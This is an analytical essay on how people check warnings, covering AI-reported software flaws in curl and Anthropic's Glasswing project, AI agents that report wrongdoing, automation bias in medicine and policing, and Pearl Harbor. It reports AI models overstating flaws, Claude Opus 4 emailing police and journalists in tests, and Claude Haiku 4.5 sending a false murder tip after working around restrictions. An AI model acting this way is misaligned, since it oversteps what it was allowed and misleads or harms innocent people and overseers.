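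Throughout July, curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports, in effect setting a threshold that no warning could cross. Stenberg (2026) judged the break a great success in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts from those months. The maintainers recovered, and paying customers, who kept their support, noticed no difference. That is weak evidence that the break was safe, because a missed flaw would come to light only when someone exploited it. Stenberg wrote that he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause, though he would be surprised if they had.

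That autumn, curl received a report of a flaw that it rated HIGH, a level it had used only twice since 2021. The project brought its next release forward to October 14 to fix it, along with 21 lesser vulnerabilities. If the same report had arrived at the start of July, nobody would have read it for about a month.

Since October 26, curl has sorted reports by severity instead. Reporters must post suspected low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities on a public page, where anyone can help assess them, and send only more serious ones privately. Stenberg admits that attackers can also read the page and will have a little longer to exploit the flaws posted there. He accepts this risk because the maintainers can quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions are below high severity. A reporter could also post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, but he says reporters almost never understate a flaw's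 severity.

### Real faults that don't matter much

Running a reproducer can show that a fault exists, but not whether it matters. Most of the disagreements that curl's maintainers have with reports from the newer AI models are about whether a fault matters.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May someone with access ran it on curl's code, and it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one, of low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg's newsletter of June 12 describes a similar result from a security engineer who spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models. The engineer reported 22 issues, and curl was treating one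 of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

A bigger batch came in November, when an Anthropic scanning service emailed curl to disclose "45 security vulnerabilities". Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The opposite of the truth | 1 |

In the last case, the model's proposed fix would have replaced correct code in curl with a version that introduced the vulnerability the model was warning about. Reviewers therefore need to check a proposed fix separately from the warning it comes with.

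About 91% of the scanner's 45 findings pointed to something that needed fixing, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Either figure could fairly be called the scanner's precision. The 11% figure is low partly because curl had begun to classify more far-fetched flaws as ordinary bugs.

Stenberg says models often reach these far-fetched flaws by combining curl's options in ways that no real application would. A reproducer for such a flaw may work every time, but only someone who knows how people use the program can say whether the fault would ever occur outside the test.

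Some minor flaws still deserve attention. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that two companies that tested Mythos Preview saw it chain low-severity bugs into a serious attack. A maintainer who rates each flaw on its own could therefore underrate some of them.

### Thousands of findings, few reviewers

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it gave about 50 partner organizations access so they could secure their own software. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, describes how the company handles the possible flaws the model finds in those projects. Anthropic or an outside security firm first reproduces the flaw and rates its severity again. If the flaw is real, they check whether a fix already exists, then write a detailed report to the software's maintainers, who design and release a patch. By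 convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that people can update before attackers learn of the flaw.

The model reported 23,019 flaws in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202 by the time of the update. They judged that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were as serious as rated. This means about 28% were real but overrated, about three times the share that were not real.

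Maintainers were harder to convince. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, studied Anthropic's public ledger of its findings nearly five months into the project. Among the flaws with ratings from both, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers know better than a model or an outside firm how people use their software, so there is good reason to prefer their rating. But they also have a motive to rate flaws low, the reverse of the bounty hunters' motive, because a high rating means urgent work and some embarrassment for them.

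Garrity also doubts that more than 90% of the findings are real, because the ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. But these counts probably overstate the share of false findings. Maintainers had received another 2,096 findings that nobody had yet recorded as fixed, and withdrawing a bad report probably takes less time than patching a real flaw, so the bad ones would show up first. Some reports may also have been withdrawn for reasons other than being false. However, Anthropic hasn't said that the findings it sent for review were a random sample. If they weren't, the 90.6% may not hold for the thousands that nobody has checked, most of which the model rated as less serious.

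Outsiders can't settle this, because the details of most findings are still secret. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Secrecy is reasonable because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but it leaves the company as the main source on how accurate its own model is. Garrity also found that Anthropic listed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard but 202 in its ledger, which gives some reason to doubt its records.

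Human labor limits how quickly AI-written warnings can be checked. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) counted 21,119 findings that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed by May 22. By Garrity's count, the total had reached 26,153, of which only 2,736 had entered the ledger. At that pace, about 550 a month, the rest would take more than three and a half years to work through, even if the model found no more flaws.

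Sending every finding to the maintainers at once would only move the backlog to them. Some maintainers asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 by May. Others asked the company to slow down, because a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. But delaying a report can waste most of the effort of checking and reporting the flaw. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

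Recipients of warnings fix flaws faster when they own the code and have paid staff. Business customers of another Anthropic tool used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Maintainers of the open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them. The company says the businesses were faster largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

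Some of the unchecked findings are probably important. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and built an attack that would have let a criminal forge the certificate of a bank's website. wolfSSL has since patched the flaw. An overloaded maintainer has to find warnings like this one among hundreds that describe bugs no user will ever run into.

### When acting on a true warning does harm

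Patching software that people are using can break something. In November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported for the Associated Press that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. Organizations are rushing to patch flaws that AI tools have found before hackers can use them, and this haste can cause new faults.

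The evidence ties only one of these outages to the race to patch. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to that patching. The Trump administration said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. It would therefore be wrong to blame all of them on AI-found flaws, but the agency's case shows that acting too fast on a true warning can still cause damage.

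The earlier rule for when to act doesn't allow for this, because it treats acting on a true warning as free. Suppose a rushed patch does C units of harm on average, whether or not anyone would have attacked. Let p now be the chance that an attacker uses the flaw before a slower, better-tested patch would be ready, and M the harm the attack would do. If the rushed patch would stop the attack, it is worthwhile when:

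p > C/M

With C at 10 and M at 1,000, a 1% chance of attack is enough to justify rushing the patch. If the flaw is trivial and an attack would do only 8 units of harm, no chance of attack is high enough, and the organization should wait for the tested patch even if it's certain that the flaw is real. An inflated severity rating can therefore be as harmful as an invented flaw. A reviewer who confirms the flaw but accepts the model's severity rating unchecked may approve an emergency patch that does more damage than the flaw would have.

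### Agents that report wrongdoing

A reviewer can't check an AI agent's report of a crime by rerunning a program, so they have to start from whatever the agent sent.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes safety tests in which a user was committing serious wrongdoing. If the model had command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative", it often took drastic steps, such as locking the user out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one example, it found signs of faked clinical trial data and wrote to the US drug regulator. Anthropic warned that this behavior could misfire if people gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

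SnitchBench, which the software developer Theo Browne released soon afterward, gives models the internal records of a fictional company that is covering up problems in a drug trial. It counts how often each model contacts the authorities or the press. Models differed widely, and they reported much more often when told to act boldly. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues also found large differences between models. Prompts that urged the agent to act morally increased reporting, while more tools and a detailed workflow reduced it. An organization can therefore change how often its agents report by rewording their instructions, perhaps without meaning to.

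These tests mainly stage cases in which someone is guilty, so they measure something like sensitivity. They are much less informative about false alarms. To measure those, researchers would need many innocent cases that look bad, such as a fraud-training exercise, an auditor's practice file or a novelist's notes. In a sense, the tests themselves are such cases, because the companies and crimes were made up. If the agents' emails had gone to real regulators, every one would have been a false alarm.

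### What a detective could have checked

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip while it was only doing a practice task. It had observed no crime, so the tip wasn't whistleblowing. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions banned several risky steps, such as signing in to a site, buying things or sending anything destructive, but didn't forbid filling in and submitting a form. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but the model had to infer that from the instructions.

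The full text gave a reviewer very little to check. It placed the supposed sighting near a street named on the police's own page, so the tip contained no specific fact that its author couldn't have copied. Its author also asked for a reply but gave no contact details. A detective who noticed these two things would have had good reason to doubt the tip, though a nervous human witness might have written something similar.

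Anthropic's records were much better evidence, because they could show that the author was a model doing an exercise. But the company didn't discover the tip until September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and took another nine days to tell the police. Until the company searched its records, nobody who could have proved the tip false knew that it existed. If the form had said that an AI agent filled it in and named the company running the agent, a detective could have settled the matter with one call.

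According to Fortune, Anthropic attributed most of the unintended actions it disclosed that day to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and said it was changing Claude's training. The change may make such tips rarer, but it won't help anyone who still receives one.

### A ladder for agents' reports

Slavkovik and colleagues want to replace improvised emails with fixed channels. As described earlier, their scheme takes an agent's report about its producer, the company that made or deployed it, from internal compliance to an independent auditor and then to a regulator. They presented it at AAMAS 2026, a conference on systems of multiple agents, and wrote it as a set of formal conditions. A disclosure is a candidate for protection only if it breaks a duty of secrecy, concerns the producer and arrives through an authorized channel. It must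 then pass four further tests:

protected report = candidate + privileged access + serious allegation + consistency + correct level

Privileged access can come from the agent's role or its system permissions. The agent escalated to the correct level if it went to internal compliance, or higher in an urgent case. If compliance fails to act within limits set in advance, the case can move up to the auditor or regulator.

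Suppose a website's consent tool keeps collecting data from people who refused, which Slavkovik and colleagues say studies have found in practice. A reporting agent built into the tool would first inform the company. If the company did nothing, the report would go to an auditor and eventually to users and regulators. The scheme suits this case unusually well because an auditor could come close to reproducing the evidence by refusing consent and watching what the tool sends.

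The consistency test checks only whether a claim is coherent and whether reliable evidence contradicts it. A report with no evidence attached could therefore pass, and so could one whose invented details happen to fit the records. Reports that pass are then investigated, so passing isn't a finding of guilt, but an agent that often invents plausible allegations would cause many investigations.

To protect a pseudonymous agent, the scheme stores its real name in a vault and logs every time an investigator looks it up. This may not protect the agent much because, as Slavkovik and colleagues point out, its producer can monitor and modify both its behavior and its internal workings. A company that disliked a report could probably find the agent in its own logs or train its next model not to make such reports. The scheme also doesn't define an urgent case, even though urgency determines whether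 an agent may go straight to a regulator.

### Whether agents should report outside the organization

The case for outside reporting is that the people who run an internal channel may be the wrongdoers. Companies know far more about their products than users or regulators do, and AI agents process more data than any human auditor could read. If a firm is hiding deaths in a drug trial, a message to its compliance office may only give it time to delete the records. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that in some contexts agents have a duty to escalate evidence of severe wrongdoing by the people they work for, as long as they follow the escalation ladder.

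The first argument against letting AI agents report crimes to the authorities is that serious crimes are rare. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks, of which 100 involve a serious crime, and they report half of the crimes and one in 10,000 of the innocent tasks. The authorities would receive 50 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, each accusing a person or a company. Under 5% of the reports would be true, and the authorities would have no quick way to tell which. Software maintainers struggled with warnings even though a far higher share of them were true and they could check them by running the code.

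An agent also sees only part of the evidence. A payment that looks like a bribe in one folder may have an innocent explanation in another that the agent can't open. Someone could also plant false documents to make an agent accuse a rival. Slavkovik and colleagues concede that a channel that lets an agent send confidential material to outsiders is a security risk, because an attacker could use it to steal that material. They add that the law hasn't settled who is liable for a wrongful report, or whether the European Union's protections for human whistleblowers extend to people who build a reporting agent.

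Reports about users also raise a privacy problem. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart speaker that overhears people planning a terrorist attack and a smart house that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. They favor very strong privacy protection in the home and want regulators, rather than the device, to decide when that privacy may be breached.

Developers' published rules are more cautious than the ladder. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should basically rule out unauthorized reports to outsiders for now. Anthropic accepts that such a report could in principle be right if the misconduct is severe and Claude has exhausted its other options. But it thinks Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, that mistakes would do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling these reports. OpenAI's September 2025 Model Spec limits models to an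 agreed scope of autonomy, which leaves little room for a report that nobody requested.

On present evidence, the cautious rule seems right for reports about users and strangers, since nobody has published how often these reports are correct and a false one can send police to an innocent person's home. The rule is harder to defend for reports about developers, because the company that writes it benefits when such reports aren't made. An independent auditor with access to the records would be a reasonable compromise, because the auditor could check an agent's claim before anyone made a public accusation and the company couldn't suppress the claim.

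### What a checkable warning contains

Stenberg's complaints about AI-written reports suggest that length is no substitute for content. They run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, when what he wants is a short opening paragraph by a human followed by the full report. Beyond that summary, a reviewer needs at least four things:

| | Software flaw | Suspected misconduct |
|---|---|---|
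| Raw evidence | The program's actual output and the exact version of the code | The original message or log, complete and with its date |
| Steps to reproduce | A test case and the settings it needs | Where the reviewer can find the same record without the agent's help |
| Origin | The model, who ran it, and whether a person has confirmed the result | The same, plus the agent's instructions and whether it was taking part in a test |
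| What was not examined | Whether the documentation already describes the behavior, whether a fix exists, whether real programs could trigger the fault | Files the agent couldn't open, people nobody asked, innocent explanations nobody ruled out |

Raw evidence has to be separate from the model's account of it. In Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme, each report has one field for the agent's claim and another for logs and sensor records. A severity rating also needs its reasons, so that people can check it. Anthropic's ledger listed ratings without the measures behind them, so Garrity couldn't work out why Claude and the maintainers disagreed so often.

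The last row is the easiest for writers of warnings to leave out. In the May scan of curl, three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities would have needed less work if the model had stated that it hadn't compared them with the documentation, because the maintainers would have known where to look first.

A model can make up the contents of all four rows, and people can lie about where a report came from, as curl's reporters did when the form asked about AI. So the second row matters most. If the reviewer can run the test case herself, or pull the original record from a system that the agent can't write to, she doesn't have to trust the author.

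## How an AI's verdict sways the person who checks it

A reviewer who can open the original record may not bother if a machine has already described its contents. This is automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission means acting on a wrong alert, as when an officer stops a car because a camera misread its plate. An error of omission means overlooking a danger that the machine didn't flag, as when a radiologist misses a tumor on a scan that software marked as normal.

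Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies, so following a machine isn't always a mistake. A doctor who is right 70% of the time would usually do well to follow software that is right 90% of the time. But most warnings about rare dangers are false, so a reviewer who always follows them will usually be wrong.

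### Why people defer

Researchers have proposed several reasons why an AI's verdict sways the person checking it. Accepting an answer takes less effort than gathering evidence. People may also treat the machine as a colleague who shares responsibility for the result, and work less hard, as people often do in groups. An alert or highlight also draws attention away from other things, so a person may look directly at a gauge that contradicts the machine without taking in the reading.

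Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that attention plays a central part in automation bias. They found the bias in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals, and judged that training and instructions don't prevent it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. If so, reviewers are most likely to defer to the warnings that are hardest to check, such as an AI agent's long account of a suspected fraud.

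### Experiments with wrong advice

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known early experiment, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). They had 80 student volunteers fly a basic simulator and watch its gauges. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that announced problems and recommended actions. These students responded correctly to only 59% of the events the computer failed to announce, while students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the gauges contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the computer about 65% of the time, even though the researchers had told them the gauges were always right.

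*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared how people did the same tasks with and without a computer aid. People with the aid did modestly better when it was correct. Whether such an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails.

An AI's verdict can also sway professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the scale doctors use to grade how suspicious it looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

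| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps between results with right and wrong suggestions overstate the harm because they include the help that radiologists got from the right ones. To measure the harm alone, researchers need to know how the same radiologists do without any suggestion.

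In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with an AI tool's marks and once without. In some scans the tool had marked a harmless quirk of the vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, the last result is weak evidence that the marks don't sway experts, especially since the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

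Knowledge of AI, as distinct from knowledge of the job, may affect how readily people follow an AI's advice. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The predicted chance of switching after an AI's suggestion was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so some of the drop among those with the most background could be people rejecting good advice.

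Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked at wrong advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the predicted chance of following an AI's wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but this description made little difference to the civilians.

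Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice rounds compared with 52% for the civilians, which is close to chance. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but couldn't adjust for everything that makes West Point cadets unusual.

### Doctors with faulty advice from language models

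The older experiments don't reflect what AI can do now, and two of them simulated the software. More recent trials use language models, which can give a wrong answer and a persuasive argument for it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Doctors deferred to the recommendations even though they didn't have to consult them. About 70% of the participants chose to, according to NEJM Clinician.

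The adjusted difference averaged 14 percentage points across all six patients. If the planted errors affected only the three patients they concerned, scores for those patients must have fallen by about 28 points. The training clearly didn't make the doctors immune to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

In the trial just described, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong, far more than a doctor would expect from a good model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a study that left the model's natural errors in place. In it, 46 skin doctors each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and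 replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

The two trials are consistent, because advice that is mostly right can raise a doctor's average score while still leading her into errors she wouldn't have made alone. "Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness" cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals with the same pattern, in which correct advice helped a great deal and incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were unaided.

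### People who reject correct advice

People also ignore machines that are right, especially after seeing them make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model perform, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Frequent false alarms can have a similar effect, which is part of alert fatigue.

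Kahn and colleagues cite the case of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but under extreme stress the crew went with their own wrong judgment instead. Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably greatly overstates distrust, because it seems to include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

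In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right in 171 cases, and the doctors rejected the AI's answer in 61 of them. In another 48 cases the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, and the doctors gave up their own answer in 17. The doctors therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice. If they had accepted every answer from the AI, they would have scored about 87.5%, higher than the 82.6% they reached by using their judgment.

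*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial with a similar result, in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. As models get better, overruling them does more harm. A hospital that worries only about automation bias could therefore make its doctors less accurate by urging them to be skeptical.

The skin study is a poor guide to most of the warnings that reviewers see. Its AI was right about seven times in eight. A sepsis alert is right about one time in five, and in the earlier example of violent threats, a flagged chat was a real threat less than one time in 100. If most of a system's warnings are wrong, reviewers have to overrule most of them to be useful.

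### What police checked before stopping a car

Flock Safety, a US company, sells cameras that read license plates and alert the police when a plate is on a list, such as one of stolen cars. Its alerts are a good test of human review because an officer can compare the plate with the alert by eye and ask a dispatcher to look up the car.

In Gunnison, Colorado, a police officer acted on a camera's alert even though dispatch had contradicted it. Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026) reports that the camera misread the plate of a car carrying a mother and two Black teenagers. Dispatch checked and cleared the car twice. According to a police report and body-camera video obtained by 9NEWS, a Denver television station, the officer kept following the car after dispatch found no record of a theft, then stopped it with his gun drawn. The department later apologized and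 stopped responding to Flock alerts, which prevents another such stop but also means officers will ignore alerts about cars that really are stolen.

In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, stopped a journalist who was test-driving a Range Rover after a Flock camera marked it as stolen. Hoggard (2026), in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, blames the camera. Techdirt's *Expansion Of Flock Camera Systems Is Leading To Even More False Positives* (2026) traces the error to an incomplete record of a stolen plate. The Range Rover had New Jersey plates, on which two of the digits are smaller than the other characters. Someone had entered the stolen plate into the system without its small digits, and the cameras also ignored those digits on passing cars, so every plate with the same five large characters matched.

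Police tracked the Range Rover for days before four patrol cars boxed it in, and officers approached with their hands on their guns. If anyone compared the full plate numbers beforehand, they missed the difference. The repeated alerts all came from the same incomplete record, so they didn't confirm one another. Four other cars with similar plates also set off alerts in Minnesota that week.

In some cases the police searched Flock camera records for a suspect. Hughes (2026) reports in *Flock Cameras Lead Police To Identify Wrong Car In Road Rage Case* that a driver in Lexington, Kentucky, told police about a dark-colored Ram 2500 pickup. Officers used Flock to look for it, settled on the wrong truck, and surrounded the wrong house at 4 a.m. Many trucks fit that description, so a match was weak evidence that they had found the right one. In an earlier Colorado case that Techdirt describes,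 a camera placed a woman's truck near the scene of a package theft. The officer issued her a summons on her doorstep without watching the video from her truck, which helped show that she hadn't been there.

Flock describes its alerts as investigative leads, which officers should check before acting. *Flock Camera Alerts Lead to Armed Stops of Innocent Drivers, Records Show* (Focal News, 2026) found that officers in Wisconsin, Arkansas and Virginia had treated the alerts as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, and had sometimes ignored evidence at the scene that contradicted them.

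These cases reached the news because they went wrong, so they can't show how often police mishandle an alert. Automation bias may not be the only cause, since haste or prejudice could lead to the same stop. But the Gunnison case shows that requiring a check isn't enough. The department also needed a rule that an officer may not stop a car because of an alert once dispatch has cleared it.

### How much protection a deferential reviewer adds

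In the earlier example of a chat service, the software raised 90 true warnings and about 10,000 false ones, and the reviewer escalated 90% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. Those rates assumed that she checked every warning. Suppose instead that she accepts a share *a* of the warnings without checking them, and checks the rest as carefully as before. Then she escalates:

share of false alarms escalated = a + (1 − a) × 0.02

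share of real threats escalated = a + (1 − a) × 0.90

| Warnings she accepts unchecked | False alarms escalated | Real threats escalated | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 81 | 29% |
| 10% | 1,180 | 82 | 6.5% |
| 50% | 5,100 | 86 | 1.6% |
| 80% | 8,040 | 88 | 1.1% |
| All | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |

A reviewer who accepts the AI's verdict without checking 80% of the time stops only about a fifth of the false alarms, so precision is hardly better than with no reviewer. Even a reviewer who does this only 10% of the time escalates almost six times as many false alarms as one who always checks. The only benefit of deferring to the AI is that the reviewer wrongly dismisses slightly fewer real threats.

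Deference does similar damage when the software flags nothing. Suppose a radiologist would find 90% of the tumors that the software misses if she read every scan carefully. If she reads only one in five of the unmarked scans carefully and trusts the software on the rest, she will find 18% of those tumors.

The model assumes that the reviewer skips checks at random. A sensible reviewer would skip the clearest cases and check the doubtful ones, which would give more protection than the table suggests. An organization can roughly tell whether a reviewer is checking warnings by looking at the share she confirms. In this example, a careful reviewer would confirm about 3%. A reviewer who confirms 80% is almost certainly not checking most of them.

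### Designing the review

One inexpensive safeguard is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The skin doctors did this, and they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases in which the AI contradicted it. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether recording an answer helped. AI Consilium describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it first or used it as a second opinion. The case for recording a judgment first therefore rests less on proven gains in accuracy than on measurement, since a manager can then count how often reviewers give up a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

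A stricter version is to withhold the machine's verdict or score. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers did much better on the harmless scans when they couldn't see the AI's false marks. But hiding the marks would also take away their help in finding real aneurysms, and hiding a score would remove information about which warnings are stronger. A reasonable compromise is to reveal the score after the reviewer has recorded a judgment, and to send the case to someone else if the score and the judgment conflict.

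Withholding the score doesn't work if reviewers know that the software flagged everything in their queue. The organization can address this by mixing in a random sample of cases the software didn't flag. Reviewing these cases takes time, but it also lets the organization estimate how many dangers its software misses.

An organization can also add test cases with known answers. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. For warnings, the most useful tests are ones where the AI is plainly wrong. Out of 100 planted false alarms, the careful reviewer in the earlier example would escalate about two, and one who accepts 10% of warnings unchecked would escalate about 12. Such a test can therefore detect modest deference that would be hard to notice in daily work. Someone has to withdraw each test before it leads to action. The tests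 must also look realistic, or reviewers will learn to recognize them and be careful only with those.

Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 difficult cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those with no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors spot the model's errors.

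Their figures on wrong diagnoses don't clearly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation. The reasoning may have helped them in other ways, and the model's answers were slightly more accurate in that format. Radiologists did worst with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, following a wrong top choice 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because a list with a short justification for each item looks thorough. These rates are rough because they come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format.

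In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, however, showing doctors a model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of a biased answer. AI Consilium cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Citations have a stronger effect, whether the AI is right or wrong. When the skin doctors had been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% if they thought none did. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the AI's, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. The doctors had reason to give the sources weight, since the AI was right 93% of the time when a source supported its answer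 and 66% of the time when none did. But a source can seem to support a false claim, so a reviewer checking an AI-written warning should look for evidence against the claim as well as reading what the AI cites for it.

Some experimental evidence supports holding reviewers accountable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people answer for probably matters a great deal. A company that judges reviewers mainly by how many warnings they clear in an hour gives them a reason to follow the machine. If it punishes them only for missed threats, they will escalate nearly everything.

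Adding a second person helps only if the two work separately. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulator were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong advice from the computer and to miss events it didn't announce. Training about automation bias reduced only the first kind of error.

Suppose two reviewers each accept 10% of the warnings in the chat example unchecked, and the company escalates only those that both confirm. If their errors are independent, the company escalates about 139 false alarms, down from 1,180. But it also escalates fewer real threats, about 75 instead of 82, because either reviewer can dismiss one by mistake. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it, the second review adds cost but no protection.

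## Stating how likely a warning is, and why true warnings are disbelieved

A reviewer who has checked a warning and found it credible must still convince the people who can act on it. Intelligence agencies have often failed to do this, and official inquiries and historians have examined the failures in detail. The United States had plenty of evidence that an attack was coming before Pearl Harbor in 1941, as did Israel before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, but neither acted on it in time.

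### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The best-known explanation of why the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the United States comes from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). As RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) sums it up, Americans didn't see the signals amid the noise. A signal is evidence that points to the real danger, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. Signals are easy to pick out after an attack, when everyone knows which danger was real, but beforehand the same evidence fits several predictions.

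*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes the last days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. On November 27 the US Navy warned that Japan seemed ready for a "sudden aggressive move in any direction", but its analysts in Hawaii expected the target to be Malaya. Three days later Japanese forces changed their radio call signs. The carriers sailing toward Hawaii kept radio silence while stations on land sent false messages, and a US Navy intelligence officer assumed the carriers were still near Japan. About an hour before the attack, radar on Oahu picked up approaching aircraft. The duty officer told the radar operators the planes were American bombers arriving from the mainland, and didn't radio them to check.

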